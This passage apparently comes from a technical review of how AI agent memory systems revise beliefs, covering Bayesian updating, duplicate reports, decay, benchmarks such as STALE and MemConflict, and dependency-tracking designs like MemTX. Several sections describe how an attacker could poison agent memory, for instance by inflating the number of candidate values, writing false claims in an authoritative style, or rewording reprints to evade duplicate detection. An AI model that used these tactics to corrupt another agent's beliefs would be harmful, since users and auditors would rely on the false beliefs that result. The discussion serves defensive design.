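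The sum is exactly right only under certain conditions. *Split the Labor* (2026), which uses log-odds to combine several sources' judgments, proves that its version gives the true probability if, among other conditions, the error rates are exact and the sources are independent once the truth is fixed. Independence here means that one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

### When repetition can overturn a belief

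The results under this heading are derivations from the formula, not experimental findings.

When there are n possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the stated value by r(n−1)/(1−r). This factor exceeds 1 only if r exceeds 1/n. Above that threshold, enough independent reports will overturn any belief held with a probability below 1. In the example, MongoDB becomes more likely than not after one report at r = 0.95, two at r = 0.8 or six at r = 0.6.

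With two values the threshold is 0.5, so reports at r = 0.5 or below, such as anonymous comments, can't raise the probability of MongoDB, no matter how many arrive. This is an advantage over last-write-wins and counting messages. In a simulation in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a flood of false reports also failed at or below this threshold.

The threshold is lower when there are more possible values. With five possible databases it is 0.2, because a source that guesses at random would be right a fifth of the time. Three reports at r = 0.4 would then raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to about 0.68, whereas with two values they would lower it. An attacker might be able to exploit this, because Nous adds a value to its list whenever a report names a new one. The attacker could mention three more databases first, then repeat the false claim from a channel that the two-value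 threshold would have blocked. A designer who relies on the threshold should therefore fix the number of values in advance or set r with the current number in mind.

The formula also counts a report as evidence against its own claim when the source's reliability is below the threshold. Suppose the agent gives web pages r = 0.2, and two pages correctly say that the project uses PostgreSQL. With two possible values, the first page lowers the probability of PostgreSQL from 0.9 to 0.69 and the second lowers it to 0.36, so the agent now believes the project uses MongoDB.

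That is the right conclusion if r = 0.2 means that these pages are wrong four times out of five. But a designer who assigns 0.2 to an unknown website probably means that the agent should ignore it, which in this formula requires r = 1/n. One solution is to assume that the source knows the answer with probability q and otherwise picks a value at random. Its reliability is then q + (1−q)/n, which never falls below 1/n, so a report from a distrusted source may have no effect but never counts against the value it reports. The agent can then no longer learn from a source that is systematically wrong, but this seems a small loss, since an attacker who noticed a reliability set below 1/n could exploit it by denying whatever they wanted the agent to believe.

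### Copies and independent reports

The second report raised the probability of MongoDB from 0.31 to 0.64 because it was independent of the first. If two more people had forwarded the first developer's message instead, the agent should have stayed at 0.31. An agent that counted all three messages as independent reports would have reached 0.88.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) defines a report as redundant if it adds no information about the question beyond what the admitted reports already provide. The definition doesn't depend on who sent the report or how they worded it. A forwarded message is therefore redundant even when reworded, while two reports from the same person can both add information.

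Reports are often only partly independent. Two developers may both rely on the same set-up guide, for example, but each may also have looked at the server. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* multiplies the value of m reports by 1/[1+ρ(m−1)]. With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. The paper also estimates a correlation of about 0.72 between a language-model agent's errors when it repeatedly extracts information from the same document, so an agent learns little by rereading its configuration file.

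In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the corresponding figures for yes-or-no questions and tested whether language models match them. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and every report had a reliability of 0.65. When the three reports from one source agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 if they were exact copies.

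The prompt told the models how the reports were produced, including how strongly they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three exact copies a weight of about 2.9, nearly as much as three independent reports. An agent in ordinary use would have a harder task, because nobody tells it how strongly its sources depend on one another.

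A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that this helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and in the independent case their answers went from nearly exact to typically about 0.2 away from the correct probability. Counting each source once is therefore cautious, but it discards real confirmation along with the copies.

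Models can also mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models news reports of false claims about invented people, so that the models had little other evidence to use. When they replaced one report with three identical reprints from different outlets, the share of false claims accepted rose from 0.06 to 0.71 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.21 to 0.90 for phi4, both small models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 0.64 of the claims from a single report and showed no significant rise with three reprints, but it accepted none when a note stated that the reprints came from one wire story.

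Software can supply such notes if it can detect the copies. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet by comparing short runs of words. The same method caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. An attacker can therefore evade text matching easily, so an agent also needs to record where each report came from. Even those records may not reveal every dependence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

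*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains the model itself to give consistent answers no matter how often a report has been relayed, while still responding to new evidence.

### Arguments instead of reports

Some beliefs rest on arguments, and an argument has no obvious reliability in the sense of r. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built an update rule for agents that simulate debates. A language model splits each message into separate arguments for or against a proposition, and each argument gets a strength s between 0 and 1. The engine then computes:

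L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

Here p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against. The weight γ equals a setting called anchoring (a) for arguments the agent starts with and a setting called uptake (u) for those it receives later. A final step converts L, which behaves like log-odds, into a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour). An argument of strength 0.8 moves L by 0.15 at an uptake of 0.2 and by 0.59 at an uptake of 1.

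Under this rule, a weak argument still counts slightly for the side it supports, which avoids the awkward consequence of the Bayesian formula. It also means no argument is too weak to count, so about 170 different opposing arguments of strength 0.1, at an uptake of 0.2, would cancel a stance of +0.93. To guard against repetition, the engine compares each new argument with those on the same side and keeps only the stronger of two similar ones. In a controlled test, repeating an argument three or five times left the stance unchanged. That suits a debate, where hearing an argument again provides no new reason, but it would be wrong for factual reports, where independent confirmation is evidence. If a second developer independently confirmed the move to MongoDB, the engine would ignore one of the two reports because they are similar.

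To test the settings, Yang and colleagues ran 15-round debates on compulsory voting against a fixed opponent. In the uptake test, all agents started at about +0.93. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, their final stance was +0.81 at an uptake of 0.2 and −0.49 at an uptake of 1. With uptake held at 0.4, the final stance rose from −0.37 at the weakest anchoring to +0.80 at the strongest. Two other models showed the same pattern. These results confirm that the settings work, but they do not show how language models form beliefs, because the engine computes the stance and passes it to the model.

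The team also replayed the discussions of 2,495 people who had reported their opinions before and after. The engine's error in reconstructing final opinions was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. For the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, the errors were 0.395 and 0.718, but the researchers could identify this group only from the final opinions.

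In 869 of 2,441 replayed records, two different settings led to the same final stance after differing by at least 0.20 along the way, so an auditor needs more than the final number to reconstruct how an agent responded to evidence. In the older version of the engine that ran the debates on voting, archiving an argument did not undo its effect on the stance, but the newer version recomputes the stance from the arguments still in force.

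### Keeping several conclusions

BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory*, stores several conclusions about the same attribute and gives each its own number. If a new observation supports a conclusion with probability p, and the strength of the evidence is Δ, the new value is:

p′ = 1 − (1−p)(1−Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

This is the Noisy-OR rule, which treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance of establishing the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every piece fails. From p = 0.7, two observations with Δ = 0.5 raise p to 0.85 and then to about 0.93. Supporting evidence can never lower p. The rule assumes that the observations are independent, so repeated copies of the same evidence would push any conclusion towards 0.99, however weak that evidence was.

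BeliefMem has a separate rule for contradictions. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, BeliefMem cuts the existing one to 0.25 and archives its old value. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. In the running example, a single message supporting MongoDB would therefore add it at 0.7 or more and cut PostgreSQL from 0.9 to 0.25, whereas Bayes' rule with r = 0.8 would leave PostgreSQL ahead. If the agent read an old set-up guide the next day, PostgreSQL would move ahead again. Under these rules the latest statement always ranks highest, as it does under last-write-wins, though the agent can still see the alternative. The numbers need not add up to 1, and the paper calls them confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

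Most of the benefit may come from letting the agent see alternative conclusions, even without their probabilities. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded in 59.9% of cases. Its success rate fell to 51.8% when the researchers hid the probabilities but kept all the conclusions, and to 28.7% when they kept only the likeliest conclusion. The probabilities mattered more on questions about long conversations, where the score fell from 42.4 to 28.5 without them and to 22.6 with a single conclusion. These comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage of keeping alternatives, because the single-conclusion version did worse on both tests than Mem0, which also stores single conclusions.

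### Decay toward uncertainty

The January note about PostgreSQL deserves less confidence in June, even if nobody has contradicted it. Nous represents this by mixing the old probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every value has probability 1/n:

P(v) after time t = λᵗ × P(v) + (1−λᵗ)/n

The retention factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and each attribute can have its own. With two possible values and λ = 0.9 per month, the probability of PostgreSQL falls from 0.9 to 0.74 in five months. One report of MongoDB at r = 0.8 then raises the probability of MongoDB to 0.59. In January, before any decay, the same report would have raised it only to 0.31. Decay helps the agent notice real changes, but it also makes beliefs that have not been confirmed recently easier for an attacker to overturn.

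The formula is exact if the attribute has a constant chance of being reset to a random value, but few facts change that way. A project's founding date never changes, while a deadline may change several times in a week, so a single λ for the whole store would be wrong for most facts in it.

BeliefMem applies decay to retrieval instead. Older entries rank lower in search, so the agent is less likely to find them, but their confidence values don't change. There is little evidence on which method is better. Nous's tests never triggered its decay, and BeliefMem's average success rate on ALFWorld stayed between 58.7% and 60.6% across all decay settings, including no decay.

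### Where the reliability comes from

All the Bayesian calculations above assume a value for r, and the results are sensitive to it. When every report had the same r, Nous did no better than last-write-wins on a test of ordinary conversation.

One source for r is the wording of the message. Nous has a language model estimate reliability from phrases such as "I think" or "confirmed", and the model gave confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. But it also gave 0.96 to false messages written in an authoritative style. By the two-value formula, one such message would raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to 0.73. If a developer truthfully wrote "I think we're on MongoDB now", a score of 0.23 would lower the probability from 0.1 to 0.03.

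Asking a model to rate the content directly has problems too. BeliefMem's Δ comes from a language model, with no check that evidence rated 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that a language model's strength ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with human judgments of argument quality. A classifier trained on similar data reached 0.72, but people can rate an argument highly even when its conclusion is false.

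An agent could instead set r by the channel through which a message arrived, and confident wording would not raise it above that value. The agent must then verify the channel, because a sender can claim that a message comes from a reliable source when it doesn't. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that such claims change how much weight models give to a report even when nothing in the conversation authenticates them. The source's track record would be a better basis for r, but the agent would have to learn afterwards which of the source's reports were true, and a source with a good record on databases may know nothing about the back-up schedule.

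## Experiments on whether models and memory systems revise correctly

A designer can write a sound rule for revising beliefs, but many memory systems rely on a language model to apply it. Researchers test how well models do this in two main ways. Some put a few facts and a correction in the context window and check what the model concludes. Others give a memory system months of simulated conversation, then ask questions whose answers changed during the conversation.

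### Corrections in the context window

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models against the AGM postulates, using 2,400 synthetic reasoning problems. It checked for success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality, a condition it calls preservation (unrelated beliefs should stay), and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates on repeated revision.

All seven models satisfied success and consistency at high rates, so they usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated inclusion and preservation. For example, a model told that back-ups start at 2 a.m. might also conclude that the team wanted to avoid busy hours, or it might forget an unrelated test command. The high score on success also has a drawback, since a model that accepts every new statement is easy to mislead.

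When the models revised their beliefs repeatedly, they kept using information that a later statement had withdrawn, and they also gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, were better at single revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models over a series of revisions. This decline matters for agents that keep notes for months, though both models date from January 2025 and newer ones may behave differently.

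Some of the postulates, such as DP2, are disputed, so a model that violates them is not clearly making a mistake. It is much harder to defend a model that keeps relying on a withdrawn statement.

The Belief-R test (2024) found that about 30 language models generally struggled to revise their conclusions. *DeltaLogic* (2026) helps separate this problem from ordinary weakness in logic by giving a model a logic problem, changing the premises slightly, and asking again. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, got 67% right the first time and 47% after the change. When the correct answer had changed, it kept its old answer 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini-instruct did much better, falling from 95% to 85%. The samples were small (30 problems for Qwen3-1.7B), but the results suggest that a model can reason fairly well from fixed premises and still revise badly.

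A model may also see both the correction and the statement it corrects, and choose the wrong one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of numbered facts and told them that higher-numbered facts were newer and replaced any older ones they contradicted. For each of 74 questions, the model first saw the newest fact and three unrelated ones. The researchers then swapped one unrelated fact for the outdated version. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 74 to 33 and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 74 to 65, with both models giving the outdated answer every time they were wrong.

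When the researchers raised the limit on search results from 64 to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results always included the newest fact.

This result is harder to interpret because the facts were artificial. One older fact correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have relied on its training rather than the older fact. A coding agent could have a similar bias if most of the web projects in its training data used PostgreSQL. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a comparison of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reports that reliance on stale evidence depends on model size and is not specific to memory. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems retire superseded facts, give them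 less weight or mark them as inactive.

### Changes that nobody announces

A system can mark a fact as superseded only if it notices the change, and people often mention a change without saying what it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 400 such cases. In some, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who said they cycle to work every day says months later that they broke a leg playing basketball.

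Language models wrote the scenarios and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the old and new statements in separate conversations and surrounded them with unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. They then asked three kinds of question about each case:

- **Direct:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **False premise:** the user rides every day, so can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
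- **Practical request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A language model judged whether each response took the change into account, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems.

| System | Same attribute: direct | Same attribute: false premise | Same attribute: request | Knock-on: direct | Knock-on: false premise | Knock-on: request | Overall |
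|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 | 1 | 22 | 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMEM | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

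The first four rows show models that read the conversations themselves, and the last four show memory systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly but rejected only 30% of the false premises. An agent may therefore correctly tell an auditor which database the project uses, yet still write a PostgreSQL script on request.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention, which indicates how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, in two Qwen models. While processing the later conversation, the models attended only weakly to the earlier one, so there was little sign that they reconciled the two before the question arrived. Correct responses to practical requests tended to coincide with more attention to the later conversation, but this correlation doesn't establish what caused the errors.

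The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4o-mini alone than with Gemini. Of the five existing systems tested, only LightMem beat GPT-4o-mini alone. LightMem's records show that when the new statement arrived, the old one was among the three most closely related memories in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. It usually kept both statements as current. For direct questions, its search then ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first 5.2%.

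The researchers built CUPMEM to try to fix this. When a new conversation arrives, a language model reviews the memories that the conversation might affect and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The system finds these memories using a fixed scheme of related topics, so a change in health can prompt it to check memories about the commute. It keeps stale memories as history but does not treat them as current. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose to 68%.

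The improvement was uneven. CUPMEM recognised about 90% of the changes when asked directly, but it scored 32% and 43% on practical requests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with about $0.02 for LightMem. The same team designed the test and the system, and the system depends on a predefined list of topics, so the overall score may not hold for other kinds of conversation.

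STALE is also limited in that every scenario contains a change. An agent that declared every old memory outdated would do very well on the direct questions. Some of the changes are debatable too. In one case, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, in relentless dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so a careful agent would ask before changing the recorded address.

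### Real updates and false contradictions

Testing whether a system updates too readily also requires statements that it should not accept. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included them in a test with 12 simulated users, each with about 52 conversations and 204,000 tokens of history. Some later statements were real updates, while others falsely contradicted a stable fact about the user. Other questions concerned preferences that hold only under certain conditions, much as a project might use PostgreSQL in production and a lighter database on developers' laptops.

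| System | Correct after a real update | Correct after a false contradiction | Correct on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |

LangMem was best with real updates and tied for worst with false contradictions, as one would expect of a system that favors new statements over old ones. But Mem0 did badly on both, and Memobase scored more than 40% on both, so a designer may be able to improve performance on one without reducing it on the other.

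A correct answer did not always mean that the system had handled the conflict correctly. Memobase answered 41.7% of the questions about contradicted facts correctly, but when asked whether there was a contradiction, it recognised one only 6.9% of the time, so it could rarely warn users about a conflict. With LangMem, the right memory was among the first three search results for 78.4% of the real updates, but only 49.7% of the answers were correct.

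*BeliefShift* compares models instead of memory systems and reports a trade-off between two of its scores. It used 2,400 histories, written by researchers or generated, in which a user's opinions on health, politics, values or products may change, and asked models to estimate those opinions after each conversation. One score measured how well a model followed changes based on new evidence. The other, the drift score, was supposed to reward models for leaving their estimates alone when there was no new evidence. With five earlier conversations to consult, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on following changes and 0.61 on drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

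However, a problem with the drift score may partly explain the apparent trade-off. The score equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual opinion. The similarity is high when both move in the same direction. If the user's opinion stays exactly the same, the similarity is counted as zero and every model gets a perfect score, however much its estimate moved. If the opinion shifts slightly, a model that follows the shift loses points.

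Another measure in *BeliefShift* avoids this problem. It is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the share of conversations without new evidence in which it did so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42, which is better evidence that GPT-4o was less selective. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

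How cautious an agent should be depends on how common true and false changes are in real use, so designers can't determine it from a test alone, even one that includes both kinds. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 statements that bear on its beliefs, and only 10 of them report real changes. If it catches 9 of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 990, it will make about 59 revisions, of which about 50 are wrong. The same agent would look excellent on a test where half the statements reported real changes. Researchers can't learn the real proportions from conversations they generated themselves, so designers need data from real use.

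Results for a memory system also depend on which model runs it. *StaleBench* (2026) examines Mem0 and LangMem, which both leave updates to a language model. In Mem0, a larger model updated a memory by rewriting its text to the current value, while a smaller model relabelled the memory and left the old text in place. An auditor who sees "update" in a log should therefore check whether the text changed.

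### Two tests of Nous

Few experiments test whether a system's revision rule makes any difference to its answers. Pranav Singh did so for Nous, his Bayesian memory, in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*

Nous keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute and logs every change. A language model first reduces each conversation to entries such as "project, database, MongoDB". Nous then applies Bayes' rule to each entry and logs the surprise of the stated value, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the value's probability before the update. If PostgreSQL has a probability of 0.9 and MongoDB 0.1, a report of PostgreSQL has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a report of MongoDB 3.3 bits.

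Nous uses the log to answer questions as well as to keep a history. After several reports of MongoDB, the probabilities retain little trace of PostgreSQL, so they don't reliably show which databases the project has ever used. For such questions, Nous searches the log and lists every value whose report was surprising enough at the time.

The first test used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people with questions about what they said. Singh removed one part of Nous at a time and tested the rest on three conversations and 385 questions. He scored the answers in two ways, by asking a language model to judge them and by counting the words they shared with a reference answer.

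| Version of Nous | Model as judge | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Last-write-wins instead of Bayes' rule | 72.5 | 36.3 |
| No list of earlier values | 66.6 | 35.4 |

Last-write-wins did as well as Bayes' rule. Removing the list of earlier values hurt performance more, mainly on questions that required several facts. The differences are small, but on this test, keeping a history seems to have helped more than using a sophisticated revision rule.

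Bayes' rule made so little difference for two reasons. Most of the questions were about facts that were stated once, or that changed and stayed changed, so the newest value was usually right. Nous also had no information about which statements to trust, so it gave them all the same reliability. In the basic formula this is 0.99, which is high enough for a single report to raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to 0.92. With that setting, Bayes' rule behaves much like last-write-wins, except when the new value's probability has already fallen to about 0.01 or below.

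For the second test, Singh wrote 60 scenarios in which people make statements about an attribute with varying confidence, and some statements are false. A language model estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, and Nous used these estimates in Bayes' rule. He compared Nous with two simple rules and with a language model that read every statement in order. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each method named the current value.

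| Scenarios | Nous | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with false statements | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Conflict between confident and hedged statements | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average of these four** | **100** | **67** | **46** | **90** |
| Confidence inverted | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

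In the last row's scenarios, the true statement was hedged and the false one was stated confidently. Nous got all of them wrong because it gave the most weight to the false statements. Singh expected his method to fail on these scenarios and included them as a check on it.

The perfect score and the zero both result from how the scenarios relate confidence to truth. In the first four groups, the confident statements were true by design. The test therefore shows that Nous can use confident wording as a guide when it is reliable, but it doesn't measure how often such wording is reliable in real messages. The sample is also small, with about 12 scenarios per group, so the ten-point lead over the model that read everything amounts to about five scenarios.

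The two tests disagree because they differ in how often statements conflict and in whether Nous has useful reliability estimates. Singh separated these factors in a simulation that used sequences of conflicting reports and no language model. When every report had the same reliability, Bayes' rule scored 67.1 and last-write-wins 73.5. When the reliabilities matched how trustworthy the sources were, Bayes' rule scored 100 and last-write-wins 74.3. Conflicting evidence alone was not enough to give Bayes' rule an advantage. A designer who can't estimate reliability may do just as well with the simpler last-write-wins rule, though it remains weak against false statements.

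### Two scores for the same answers

The two ways of scoring LoCoMo answers gave Nous scores 27.5 points apart for the same answers. On all 1,540 questions, Nous averaged 59.97 over four question types when the model judged the answers and 32.45 when they were scored by counting shared words.

The stricter score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the answer that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer. If the reference is "MongoDB since May", the answer "They switched databases to MongoDB" names the right database but scores only 0.25, because it shares one word with the reference. The wrong answer "PostgreSQL since May" shares two words and scores 0.67.

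A language model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but it can also accept answers it should reject. On open-domain questions, which often concern someone's personality or habits, Nous scored 62.5 when a model judged its answers and 10.5 when they were scored by the words they shared with the reference answers. The text that Nous retrieved for these questions contained less than half the words in the reference answers, so the judge probably accepted some answers that the memory did not support. Singh cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found that the lenient judge used for some published LoCoMo results accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The audit also found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers.

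The choice of score can decide which system looks better. A-MEM, another memory system, has an average F1 of about 32.4 on the same four types of question, almost the same as Nous's. Comparing Nous's score from the judge with A-MEM's F1 would make Nous seem nearly twice as good, and an earlier version of Singh's paper labelled the judge's scores as F1. In the smaller test, last-write-wins scored higher than Bayes' rule with the judge but slightly lower on F1.

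Although the averages match, the scores on individual question types differ widely. Nous scored 51.1 on questions about time, against 12.1 for A-MEM, but A-MEM scored 44.7 on open-domain questions, against 10.5 for Nous. The two systems also used different language models to write their answers, so some of these differences may be unrelated to memory. A fair comparison needs the same questions, answering model and scoring method. To test belief revision, it also needs questions on which an outdated belief leads to a wrong answer, and LoCoMo has few of those.

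### From the store to the action

*Operative Contexts* (2026) argues that tests of recall are incomplete because an agent can store the right belief and still act on something else. The paper distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, the information that guides what the agent does. It uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where an agent acts on information that is outdated, uncertain or meant for another situation, and the user can't see this.

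In the running example, this would happen if the agent wrote a back-up script from its leftover note on pg_dump. The developer would see the script but not the note behind it. An auditor reading the store would not find the mistake either, unless they knew which notes the agent had used.

*Operative Contexts* makes a conceptual argument and proposes tests, but reports no results from them. The tests would check whether an agent revises conflicting memories, applies each memory only where it belongs, selects what the task requires, and treats uncertain information as uncertain. A coding agent that used one project's database in a script for another would fail because it applied a memory where it didn't belong. It would also fail if it read "we may move to MongoDB" and acted as though the move had happened.

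Most of the failures in these experiments arguably began with how statements were stored. LightMem kept both the old and the new statement as current, and CUPMEM did far better by resolving such conflicts as new statements arrived. But correct storage was not enough, because CUPMEM recognised about 90% of the changes when asked directly and took them into account in fewer than half of the practical requests. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might close most of this gap.

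*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found a related weakness in newer models. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on conflicts that the available memories could not settle. The models were better at noticing and diagnosing a conflict than at adjusting their confidence or asking the user for clarification. Sometimes the step that extracted memories from the conversation had dropped part or all of the conflict, so the models could not notice it.

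A second version of *Operative Contexts* suggests letting users inspect the information that guides the agent so they can help correct it. For example, before installing the back-up script, the agent could say that it is assuming a PostgreSQL database, based on a configuration file it read in January. A developer who knew about the move could then correct the assumption, even if the agent had never recorded the message about MongoDB.

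## Withdrawing conclusions when their grounds are retracted

Suppose the agent accepts the message about MongoDB and marks its PostgreSQL belief as superseded. Its note "back-ups run with pg_dump" is still in the store, and the script it installed in March still runs every night.

CUPMEM looks for such leftovers with a fixed list of related topics. Several other designs use a derivation graph, so when the agent retracts an entry, a program follows the recorded links to everything that depended on it.

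### Following the links

The running example might have this graph:

| No. | Entry | Derived from | After the agent retracts entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The configuration file names a PostgreSQL server | (observation) | Stays |
| 2 | The project's database is PostgreSQL | 1 | Retracted |
| 3 | Back-ups run with pg_dump | 2 | Withdrawn |
| 4 | Summary of the project | 2, 3 and the notes on testing | Needs rebuilding from the notes on testing |
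| 5 | Nightly back-up script | 3 | Needs replacing |
| 6 | The build server needs pg_dump | 3, and separately a developer's remark about an old archive | Stays, because of the remark |
| 7 | Date formats in another project's PostgreSQL database | That project's code | Stays |

The program starts at entry 2 and finds the two entries that list it as a source, 3 and 4. It then repeats the search from entry 3 and finds the script and the note about the build server. It never reaches entry 7, which a search for "PostgreSQL" would return. Entry 6 stays because it has a second source, as it would in a truth maintenance system.

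The program should withdraw entry 3 before it rebuilds the summary, because otherwise the new summary could repeat the old claim about pg_dump. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws every dependent entry before it rebuilds any. In the paper's tests, six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design, because the researchers gave it a complete graph.

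Rebuilding entries was much harder than withdrawing them. MemoRepair produced a validated replacement for 5% to 45% of the entries it had a method for repairing, depending on the task and the kind of change. Attempting every possible repair raised these percentages only slightly and used more resources.

### How MemTX admits and retracts a belief

Li and colleagues built MemTX, which sits between an agent and its memory store and controls each belief from its first proposal to any later repair. In their example, a customer-support agent looks up order 841, and the lookup tool reports that the order is eligible for a refund.

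The agent's record of this has an entity (order 841), an attribute (eligibility for a refund) and a value (yes). It also contains:

- the source, with a weight for the source's authority
- the agent's confidence in the claim
- the period for which the claim is valid
- the owner, who may read or change the record, and whether it is private, shared or public
- the type of record: belief, summary, profile, index entry, shared copy or tool action
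- links to the records from which the agent derived it

The agent writes the record inside a transaction, a group of changes that other agents normally can't see until the store commits them. MemTX takes a snapshot of the visible records when the transaction opens.

A record in MemTX can be in one of eight states. It normally goes from raw to tentative, validated and then committed. From there it becomes action-safe only in transactions meant to lead to an action outside the system. The operator configures which transactions those are, so a compromised agent can't choose a laxer setting. The other three states are for records that leave this path. MemTX quarantines records that fail a check, marks records as superseded when newer values replace them, and permanently revokes records that the agent withdraws.

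Before it commits a record, MemTX makes four checks:

1. **Evidence.** The agent's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the claim is valid.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX compares the record with others about the same entity and attribute, and keeps both if their periods don't overlap. If the store committed a rival value after the snapshot, MemTX rejects the new record as late, however authoritative its source. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between two sources goes to the user. This check also rejects records derived from revoked ones, and records that would expose private information to a wider audience.
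4. **Dependencies.** The record must not descend from any record that is awaiting retraction.

None of these checks establishes whether order 841 is eligible. If the lookup tool is wrong and no other record contradicts it, the belief can pass all four.

The agent may try to pay the refund before it has committed the belief. MemTX blocks irreversible actions while any tentative record outside the snapshot, including the agent's own drafts, is unsettled, so the agent must first commit or abandon the belief. In transactions meant to lead to an outside action, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record. This second condition is weak because an action-safe record unrelated to the refund would satisfy it.

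Suppose the lookup result turns out to be wrong and the agent revokes the belief. MemTX follows the links from it and handles each dependent record according to its type. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies, which the agent can rebuild from its remaining sources. For a reversible action, it logs an obligation to undo the action, and it logs an irreversible one as "leaked". In the example, a profile summary that mentions the eligibility goes into quarantine. If the agent has already paid the refund, the log lists the payment as leaked, and an auditor can see which false belief led to it.

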